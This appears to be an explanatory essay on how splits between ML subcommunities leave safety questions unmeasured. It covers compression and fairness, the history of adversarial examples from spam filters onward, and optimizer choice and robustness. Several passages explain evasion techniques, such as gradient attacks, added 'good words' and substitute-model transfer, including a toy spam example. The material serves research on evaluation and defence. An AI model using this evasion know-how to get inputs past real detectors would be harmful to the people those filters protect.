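# Safety-relevant questions that fall between separate machine learning subcommunities

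## Separate research communities and the questions between them

Machine learning researchers work in many subcommunities, which are groups that share benchmarks, publication venues and reviewers. Some make models smaller, others defend models against manipulated inputs, and others check whether models treat demographic groups alike. A method from one subcommunity often changes something that another measures, and some of these side effects matter for safety. For example, making a model smaller may cause it to make more mistakes about people from a minority. Researchers have sometimes left such effects unmeasured for years, although they already had the tools to measure them.

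### From benchmark to publication

Most machine learning research appears at large annual conferences, and work for them usually starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and metric for comparing methods. In image classification, the dataset is a set of labelled pictures and the metric is often accuracy, the share of pictures the model labels correctly. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision, medical imaging and language, and all but five evaluated a model. The vision papers typically either introduced a new task with its own benchmark or tested a new model on a widely used one. Authors therefore know which metric they will report before they run any experiments.

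The organisers then have to find reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At that scale, organisers match papers to reviewers by topic, partly with software. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, warns its reviewers that good matches are most likely in large, popular subfields and that very novel or atypical papers are hard to place. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers promised to try to assign papers from a single subject area to each area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. They also planned forums in which chairs would settle the core standards of their "subcommunities". The plan may well make judgements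 more consistent, as intended, but it would also send a paper on shrinking models, for example, to an area chair who handles only papers on that subject throughout the review period.

Credit tends to go to work that improves on the best published result, known as the state of the art. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* reports that some reviewers at earlier conferences gave low scores to any system that fell short of it. ACL Rolling Review now tells reviewers not to reject a paper for this, since the paper may improve efficiency or fairness instead. The same guidelines class extra experiments as "nice-to-have" unless the paper's claims depend on them, which protects authors from endless demands. But if a paper claims only that a smaller model stays accurate, a reviewer who asks how the smaller size affects the error rate for a minority group must treat the question as a suggestion.

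Suppose a researcher finds a better way to delete weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. She reports size and accuracy, as earlier papers on the subject did. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS main track handbook (2026), authors should consider any suspected biases in their models, but she suspects none. Her reviewers know the earlier papers, check that she compared her method with them properly, and accept the work. The next team has to beat her result, so it reports the same measures.

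Fairness researchers usually audit standard, full-size models. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, call this "in many ways a sensible choice", because using a standard model limits how many things vary at once and makes the work look relevant to more readers. But if a company then shrinks an audited model with a new compression method and ships it, nobody has tested the shipped model for fairness, even though no one involved did poor work.

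Ruder and colleagues call the standard experiment in language processing, which uses English data and reports accuracy, "square one". In the conference papers they read, most work that went beyond square one did so in a single direction, such as efficiency or fairness, and only 6.1% of the papers combined two or more. Studies that go in only one direction miss effects that arise from combining two. A count of papers cannot show how many of the missing combined studies would have found anything worth knowing.

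### Six fields and an invented example

Compression means making a model smaller or reducing the computing resources needed to run it. Pruning removes some of its weights, quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers in this field try to shrink models as much as possible while losing as little accuracy as possible.

An optimizer, such as SGD, Adam or Muon, is the rule that updates a model's weights during training. Researchers mostly choose an optimizer based on training speed and how well the finished model performs.

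Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead it, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. "Robustness" on its own is used more loosely, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that definitions in this area vary between communities.

Group fairness means similar error rates or treatment across demographic groups. It has several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

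Privacy research studies what a trained model reveals about its training data. The basic attack is membership inference, which means determining from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in that data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the output of training. In its strictest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

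Language models add safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

An interaction is a change in one property of a model caused by a method designed for another purpose. Security researchers use the word in much the same sense. *Amulet* (2025), for example, is a software library for assessing interactions among defences and risks. An interaction can be large even when the usual metric barely changes. In an invented example, a developer tests a full model and its compressed version on the same 10,000 people, of whom 500 belong to group B.

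| | People tested | Errors, full model | Errors, compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 475 (5%) | 475 (5%) |
| Group B | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 525 (5.25%) | 575 (5.75%) |
| Overall accuracy | | 94.75% | 94.25% |

Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which most compression researchers would accept for a much smaller model, but the error rate for group B doubles. The overall error rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so a rise of ten percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of the test adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to the overall rate. If the compressed model had also made 50 fewer mistakes on group A, overall accuracy would not have changed.

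Finding the effect requires a record of each person's group, simple arithmetic to calculate each group's error rates, and enough cases. With 500 cases, the standard error on each of group B's error rates is below two percentage points, so a rise of ten points stands out clearly. With 20 cases, it would be seven to nine points, and the same rise could easily be chance.

*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) tests a distilled model on a public dataset of census records and compares error rates across groups. The largest gap between racial groups, in either true-positive or false-positive rates, grew from 0.431 to 0.490, while the largest gap between the sexes shrank from 0.093 to 0.080. The paper rightly concludes that overall accuracy is not enough to validate a compressed model. The results are weaker evidence of harm, though, because true-positive rates rose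 for every racial group, by differing amounts, and the comparison allowed groups with as few as 20 test rows.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap is an interaction that researchers could have measured with existing tools but did not, or that one subcommunity measured without another knowing. In the simplest case, nobody ran the experiment. For example, if no one had split the compressed model's errors by group, the doubling for group B would be a gap, and researchers could close it in an afternoon.

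Sometimes a result has already been published, but the people who need it read other journals and use different terms. A new experiment would then waste effort, while a search, a citation or a conversation would help. Claiming that "nobody has measured" an effect is therefore risky, because a search in one field's vocabulary can easily miss a paper written in another's.

A gap can also remain because researchers ran a test that could not have detected the effect, got a reassuring number and moved on. Ordinary metrics can fail in this way when people use them for the wrong purpose. As Hutchinson and colleagues point out, accuracy does not distinguish a false positive from a false negative. If a compressed tumour detector misses ten more tumours and raises ten fewer false alarms, its accuracy does not change. Gaps left by such tests may well last longest, because the question looks settled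 and a researcher has little to gain from reopening it.

### Fish scales and undiscovered public knowledge

Concern about gaps between specialties is much older than modern machine learning. In a 1969 essay, the psychologist Donald Campbell blamed the "ethnocentrism of disciplines" for "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps" (quoted in CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism*, 2017). Jacobs (2021), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, explains that each discipline ranks its topics and ambitious scholars work on those near the top, so topics at the edge are neglected. Campbell drew the result as tight clusters with empty space between them. He also drew his ideal, the "fish-scale model", in which narrow specialties overlap like fish scales and together cover the whole surface, without anyone having to know everything. Hodgson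 (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, stresses that Campbell wanted focused specialisms that cross disciplinary boundaries, not unlimited interdisciplinarity. In machine learning, a researcher who knew both pruning and fairness audits, but little else, would fit this model.

Jacobs objects that Campbell offered no evidence that disciplines fail and never listed the topics he thought they neglected. Jacobs also argues that scholars have good reason to take up neglected topics, especially when funding is available, and that a subject like education attracts psychologists, economists and sociologists. *Re-appraising disciplines*, a commentary based on citation practices, likewise argues that disciplines do communicate. These objections are stronger for big, fashionable subjects than for the effect of one pruning method on one fairness measure, which is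 too small a topic to attract a grant programme or several rival disciplines. The list Campbell left out is also easier to produce in machine learning, where a table with methods as rows and properties as columns shows a possible interaction in each cell. Joining two fields does not permanently solve the problem either, since CASTAC describes interdisciplinary fields that have become as closed to their neighbours as the old disciplines.

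In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and no one cites them together. In such a pair, one literature shows that A affects B and the other shows that B affects C, but the link from A to C goes unnoticed.

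Swanson's first example linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow. One set of articles showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another showed that Raynaud patients can have abnormally viscous blood. No one had published the suggestion that fish oil might help these patients. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) cites a controlled trial with 32 patients, whose investigators concluded that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold. The trial was small, but it showed that reading the two literatures together had produced a hypothesis worth testing. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples, although in two of them, both on Alzheimer's disease, the literatures were already in contact. *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections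 in the Literature*, an article in The Scientist, reported that biomedical researchers were slow to adopt the method.

*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) points out that undiscovered knowledge can be a hidden refutation as well as a missing link between two causes. A refutation is hidden when people in one field keep using a hypothesis after someone elsewhere has published the evidence against it.

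Swanson and Smalheiser also explain why such cases should multiply. Specialties split when they grow too large, which keeps each one readable, but the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of specialties. Going from ten specialties to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. The analogy with machine learning is limited because Swanson inferred his links from printed text, whereas finding out how often a particular pruned model errs on group B requires running the model, not just reading about pruning and fairness. Swanson's idea fits results that one subcommunity has and another lacks, while Campbell's empty spaces fit experiments that nobody has done.

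### Telling a gap from an ordinary delay

Scientists could have done many things earlier than they did, and most of these delays need no special explanation. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg proposed a way to identify the ones that do in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986). They call a discovery postmature if, looking back, scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, understood it, and appreciated its implications.

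Their case is Lederberg's own discovery with Edward Tatum, in 1946, that bacteria can recombine their genes sexually. The experiment was feasible in principle by 1908. Bacteriologists were busy with disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms whose crosses they could readily observe, so the problem "fell between disciplinary schools". But this division was only one of several causes of the delay. The Delft School of microbiologists bridged the two fields and still did not look for recombination, because they too believed that bacteria only divide. Experiments on bacterial variation were also distrusted because contamination so often spoiled them. And a negative result would have meant little, because only about 5% of *E. coli* strains show recombination with the techniques of 1946.

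For an interaction in machine learning, the same reasoning leads to four questions:

1. When did the ingredients for the measurement (the method, the metric and the data) first exist together?
2. When did someone first make the measurement?
3. Who made it, and from which subcommunity did they come?
4. Does the division of fields explain the delay better than cost or lack of interest?

The first three questions can be answered from dates and names, though an earlier measurement may always turn up under another name. The fourth takes judgement. If cost was the obstacle, the measurement should have appeared soon after computing or data became cheap enough. If lack of interest was the obstacle, researchers who knew both fields should have seen the question and passed it over. Linus Pauling did something similar, according to Zuckerman and Lederberg, when he left the alpha helix of proteins for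 eleven years because other problems seemed more important. The division of fields is the better explanation when the measurement was cheap, each half of it was routine somewhere, and people took an interest as soon as they saw the result. It is only weak further evidence if the person who finally did the work had ties to both fields, because anyone who combines two fields has by then learned something of each.

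Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was, and Zuckerman and Lederberg call postmaturity "retrospective conjecture". The known cases are also a skewed sample, because historians can date a delay only after it ends. Interactions that researchers still have not measured are missing from the record, and the delays in measuring them may have other causes.

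## Adversarial examples are found twice, 2004 to 2018

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, usually trace the discovery to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Researchers working on spam filters had published the same kind of result for simpler models in 2004, but Szegedy and colleagues cited none of that work.

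### Spam filtering as a game

In the early 2000s, many spam filters learned from labelled email which words were typical of spam. Spammers responded by breaking up those words with punctuation and adding innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains if the message gets through, while the filter's designer loses most from blocking legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best move against naive Bayes, a common type of filter that adds up separate evidence from each word, and called it the "minimum cost camouflage". This is the altered message that gets past the filter with the smallest total penalty.

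In a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed to account for the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. The filter began to treat words that the spammer overused as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and later they worked again.

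A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* tested attacks by spammers who did not know the filter's inner workings. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but chooses them specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through.

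| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess words from public texts | 112 | 149 |
| Send 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

When both filters were set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. It was the better filter by the usual measure, but a spammer who could test it could fool it much more easily than the other. It relied on large negative weights for certain words, so a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them to get a message through.

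### Three words that get a message through

Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 3.0. A spammer adds three words to a message that the filter would otherwise block.

| Word | Weight | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
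| pills | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| free | +1.4 | 3.4 |
| offer | +0.9 | 4.3 |
| click | +0.7 | 5.0 (blocked) |
| *added:* meeting | −0.9 | 4.1 |
| *added:* thesis | −0.7 | 3.4 |
| *added:* regards | −0.6 | 2.8 (delivered) |

The advertisement is intact, so a human reader would still recognise it as spam. To keep the additions short, the spammer first adds the words with the most negative weights.

Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be its weight. The score is g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, so adding word i changes the score by wᵢ. The gradient of g is the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. For this filter, those rates are the weights, so the gradient is the same for every message.

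### The gradient of a neural network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input. Brightening one pixel may raise the score for "dog" in one photograph and lower it in another, because the effect passes through several layers and depends on the other pixels. But the gradient at a particular photograph supplies a temporary set of weights that holds for small changes. If r is the change to the input, then

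g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + Σᵢ (∂g/∂xᵢ) rᵢ.

The chain rule gives each ∂g/∂xᵢ by multiplying the effects of successive layers. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation, but takes derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the input. An attacker shifts the input in the direction that lowers the score for the correct answer, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used this method against detectors of malicious PDF files, including small neural networks and support vector machines. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. The neural networks seemed "much more robust", but only because their gradient was close to zero for many files, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Adding a term to the attack that pulled the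 altered files towards legitimate ones made it far more effective.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a deep learning paper, introduced a faster attack that takes a single step. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The score then moves by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which grows with the number of pixels. Suppose an image has 150,000 input values, each with a gradient of size 0.01, and the attacker changes each by 0.004, about one step on a 256-step brightness scale. The total effect is 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the effect would typically be about 0.015. Good results on random noise are therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand a deliberate attack.

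The paper concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, the weakness that spammers had used against filters. On handwritten digits, the one-step attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The paper cited no work on spam or computer security.

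### What was new in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. This problem is mathematically close to finding the minimum cost camouflage, with the distance between two images in place of the cost of changing words. The change could be surprisingly small. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled all the ones shown in the paper as ostriches. Nothing in the spam work had suggested this, since anyone who opened a doctored email could see the extra words. The result also contradicted a common assumption in computer vision that a network which does well on test images will give almost identical images the same label.

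Szegedy and colleagues also showed that adversarial examples transfer: an image made to fool one network often fools another. They trained networks on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Images made for one network fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they increased the distortion from 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

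Transfer was only partly new. Biggio and colleagues had trained a substitute detector on just 100 files, labelled by the detector they meant to attack, and built their attacks against the substitute. These attacks worked almost as well on the original detector as attacks built with full knowledge of it, but both detectors in these tests used the same type of model. Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers, which made the weakness look much more general.

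### The rediscovery argument

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call 2014 the "wrong start date" for the study of attacks on machine learning. They argue that deep learning researchers rediscovered phenomena that security researchers had already explored. To show that the field was well established, they list several earlier events:

- a 2007 workshop on machine learning for computer security at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, followed by a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*;
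- a 2013 workshop on the same subject at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings;
- the AISec workshop on artificial intelligence and security, which held its tenth edition in 2017.

Several sources trace adversarial examples to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, introduced it as the first paper on the subject. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), placed the discovery in 2013, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still begins its history with the same paper. Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper in 2013 and presented it at a conference the next year, so some authors give the date as 2014. The 2013 date is reasonable for a survey of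 deep learning in computer vision, like that of Akhtar and colleagues, but it is wrong as a starting date for adversarial attacks on machine learning in general.

Biggio and Roli are also telling the history of their own work, and they slightly overstate one point. They write that the 2013 paper on evasion attacks reported the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear models, but that paper describes the target of its digit test as a linear support vector machine. The nonlinear models it attacked were PDF detectors. The digit test also allowed visible changes, so it did not demonstrate the imperceptible changes that surprised the deep learning field.

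The case for rediscovery is strongest for methods. Biggio and Roli cite a defence that used distillation to make gradients less useful to attackers. Other researchers broke it with a substitute model, which was essentially the approach of the 2013 PDF attacks. Researchers also reinvented the attacks of Biggio and colleagues that take many small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

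The deep learning researchers probably missed the earlier work because they had a different purpose. Security researchers studied detectors that real opponents were trying to beat, whereas Szegedy and colleagues, as Biggio and Roli recount, were trying to understand what networks had learned. A vision researcher with no attacker in mind had little reason to search for papers on spam. Separate venues cannot fully explain the oversight, because NIPS, one of the main conferences for neural network research, had hosted the 2007 workshop. Biggio and colleagues had even used the deep learning field's standard digits, in a test modelled on a 2006 paper from ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

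### Accuracy under rising attack

The earlier field also had a better way to test defences. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) tested eight spam filters while allowing the attacker to change more and more words. The filters combined two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, the two methods performed very similarly, so a designer could have chosen any of the eight. Once the attacker had changed 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

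*Wild Patterns* calls a graph of such measurements a "security evaluation curve". It plots accuracy against attack strength. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, as in these invented figures.

| Strength of attack | None | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 93% | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| Classifier 2 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 30% |

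An ordinary benchmark reports only the "None" column, so Classifier 2 would score higher and a paper about it would be easier to publish. But Classifier 1 is the better choice under even a weak attack. The two Hotmail filters show that such a reversal can happen in practice and that it can depend on what the attacker knows, because the more accurate filter held up better against spammers who had to guess.

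How informative a curve is depends on the attack used to produce it. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 test by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov in which the strongest attack on a nonlinear PDF detector succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. That attack was suited to linear models, and a gradient attack later showed that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. Flat gradients similarly made neural networks look more robust than they were.

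### What the delay cost

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in 2013, only a year after deep learning took off in computer vision. Researchers could have run similar tests on older, smaller networks long before, but few people would have relied on the results.

The greater harm probably came later, when researchers were designing defences. Many tested a defence only against the smallest change that fooled the model. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker has no reason to stop there and will use every change the situation allows. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later broke several defences with attacks that aimed for confident mistakes, an approach similar to the one in the 2013 PDF study. Security evaluation curves would probably have exposed weaknesses in some of these defences sooner. However, knowing the older literature did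 not guarantee adequate testing, since Šrndić and Laskov worked in computer security and still tested their detector with too weak an attack.

By 2021 the two fields shared much of their vocabulary. Akhtar and colleagues, writing for vision researchers, defined "evasion attack", "poisoning attack" and "surrogate model", terms that *Wild Patterns* had used for the older security work. Biggio and Roli had helped bring the fields together with a timeline that linked their matching findings. Some of the fields' defences were also similar. Dalvi and colleagues had already adapted a filter to simulated attacks, much as adversarial training uses adversarial examples to train a network.

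### How strict should reviewers be?

As the fields came together, machine learning researchers adopted security's strict rule of testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. Anish Athalye and colleagues did much to strengthen the case for this rule by showing that most of the defences they examined only obscured the gradient, and that an attacker could get around this. They also thought evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

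Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers now apply the rule unevenly. They write that a new defence has to be almost perfect against an attacker with unlimited access to the model, and that reviewers often reject one on suspicion that it was tested too little. But papers on attacks can assume privileged access without explaining how anyone would get it. As a result, they argue, researchers keep trying to perfect the model and neglect the system around it. All 31 defences against evasion in IBM's open-source toolbox either alter the model or filter its inputs.

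Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper from USENIX, a leading security conference, on hiding improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the full detection model and at least part of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even an attacker with partial knowledge of the log would need information about roughly 24,700 access requests in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. That comparison is rough, because the attacker could also watch colleagues' requests. The objection to assuming full knowledge of the model is stronger, since staff with that access could probably bypass the detector altogether.

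This is weak evidence about reviewers, because Eykholt and colleagues examine one attack paper in detail, which they call representative, and do not compare reviews or acceptance rates for attacks and defences. Past defences have been broken, which also gives reviewers good reason to be suspicious. Testing against an all-powerful attacker does reveal weaknesses in the model itself, which a developer needs to know about even if other safeguards would stop most attackers.

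But Eykholt and colleagues are right that such a test cannot measure how hard an attack would be in practice. They point out that attackers usually have to send a model many unusual queries, which its operator could notice and block. Lowd and Meek counted such queries in 2005. They judged that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a spammer who wanted to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

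## The choice of optimizer and robustness, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who compare optimizers on speed and accuracy seldom test robustness, and those who study adversarial robustness mostly vary the attack or the defence and keep the optimizer fixed. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD remains the default for adversarial training. Adam and the one-step gradient attack both appeared in 2014, so researchers could then have trained the same network with two optimizers and attacked both copies, but the first published comparison seems to date from about five years later.

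### Three update rules

In training, the gradient g describes how the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each weight rather than with each input. The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

- **SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves against it: w ← w − ηg. Many versions add momentum, which carries over part of the previous step.
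- **Adam** keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and divides one by the root of the other: w ← w − η·m/√v. A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as far as a weight with large ones.
- **Muon** treats each layer's weights as a matrix W. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and splits M into independent directions with different strengths, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. It then sets every nonzero strength to 1: W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

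Suppose the first gradient for a two-by-two layer has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The three optimizers take these steps, before multiplication by −η.

| Optimizer | Step | Strengths of its two directions |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Adam, like RMSProp and AdaGrad, is an "adaptive" method that scales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. AdamW is a common variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam's scaling equalises step sizes across individual weights but loses one of the two directions, while Muon equalises step sizes across the directions.

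### The 2017 debate about accuracy

By 2017 Adam had become the default in many deep learning frameworks because it trained networks quickly. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that adaptive methods such as Adam generalize worse to new data than SGD does.

"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" (2017) describes a dataset in which the first feature of each example is its label, +1 or −1, and the next two features are always 1. Each example also has features that no other example shares: one if the label is positive and five if it is negative. Only the first feature helps classify new examples, but every feature looks useful during training. Adaptive methods give all of them weights of the same size, τ. A new negative example then scores −τ + τ + τ = τ, which is above zero, so the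 model classifies it as positive, as it does every other new example.

SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights overall. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) corrected two errors in the derivation without changing the conclusion. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the corrected formulas give the first feature a weight of about 0.97 and each constant feature a weight of about 0.01. A new negative example scores about −0.95, so SGD labels it correctly.

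Wilson and colleagues also trained networks on four real tasks: classifying small photographs, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and two forms of sentence parsing. With equal tuning effort, SGD or SGD with momentum did best on new data in every task, even when an adaptive method reached an equal or lower training loss. The experiments did not include altered inputs.

### The first comparison under attack

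Khoury used the same constructed dataset to study how much an attacker would have to change an example to flip its label. For the solution that adaptive methods find, the required change shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, because every new example adds features with full-size weights. With 50 examples of each label, changing every feature by 0.01 is enough to flip a correctly labelled example. SGD's solution requires a change of about 0.25.

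The experiments on real images gave much less clear results. Khoury trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) and tested them against two attacks. One limited the change to each pixel, and the other limited the total change. For each attack, Khoury measured average accuracy as the attack grew from zero to a fixed maximum, which is the area under a security evaluation curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

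| Ordinary training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, limit per pixel | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.22 |
| Digits, limit on total | **0.49** | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Photographs, limit per pixel | 0.02 | **0.06** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Photographs, limit on total | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.19** |

The abstract says that non-adaptive methods "consistently" produce more robust models, but an adaptive method won two of these four tests. The claim fits adversarial training better, where one of the two forms of SGD came first or tied for first in all four tests, although the differences were small. On digits, the best and worst optimizers were only 0.05 apart. Khoury's theory could explain the small gap because, in linear regression, adversarial training with a limit on the total change almost always has a single best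 solution, which any reasonable optimizer should reach.

Khoury knew of no earlier work on how the choice of optimizer affects robustness. Compute requirements are a poor explanation for the delay, since networks for handwritten digits take little compute to train and attack. Someone who knew both optimization and robustness made the comparison and took its central example from the debate about accuracy.

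### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found a much clearer effect. They trained image classifiers on seven datasets and measured accuracy on clean images, images with random noise, and images altered by two kinds of attack. The robust accuracy in the table is the average over the noise and the attacks. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, which have many categories, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

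| Dataset | Clean: SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Robust: SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
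| Caltech101 | 86.0% | 88.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 89.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

Anyone choosing an optimizer by clean accuracy would see little difference and might well pick Adam. The size of the robustness gap depends partly on the test settings, because Ma and colleagues picked noise levels and attack strengths that gave similar gaps across datasets. The direction of the gap is more reliable, since they tried three strengths of each disturbance and SGD led in all but a few cases, all at the weakest setting. They found the same pattern in recordings of spoken words.

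The two studies also tuned their optimizers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Khoury chose the learning rates that gave the most robust models, whereas Ma and colleagues chose those that gave the highest clean accuracy. A developer who never tests robustness would also tune for clean accuracy, so Ma and colleagues' 2023 results probably reflect ordinary practice better.

### Why Adam's steps may leave a weakness

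Ma and colleagues trace the difference to information in images that a classifier does not need. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). When Ma and colleagues removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, starting with the weakest or the finest, the models still did well on the original test images.

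They then added noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all models about equally. Noise in higher bands did little harm to models trained with SGD but much more to those trained with Adam and RMSProp, especially on CIFAR-100. The adaptive methods had apparently produced models that were sensitive to patterns unnecessary for classifying the images.

To explain how this happens, Ma and colleagues analyse a linear model, f(x) = w·x, with the loss ½(f(x) − y)². If a pattern never occurs in the training data, the weight on it never affects the training loss, so many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. An attacker can still add the missing pattern. If the change to the input may have a length of at most ε, the most harmful change points along w and shifts the output by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. For a model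 that fits perfectly, the loss under attack is therefore

½ε²‖w‖².

Among perfect fits, the one with the smallest weights is the most robust. The remaining question is which one each optimizer finds.

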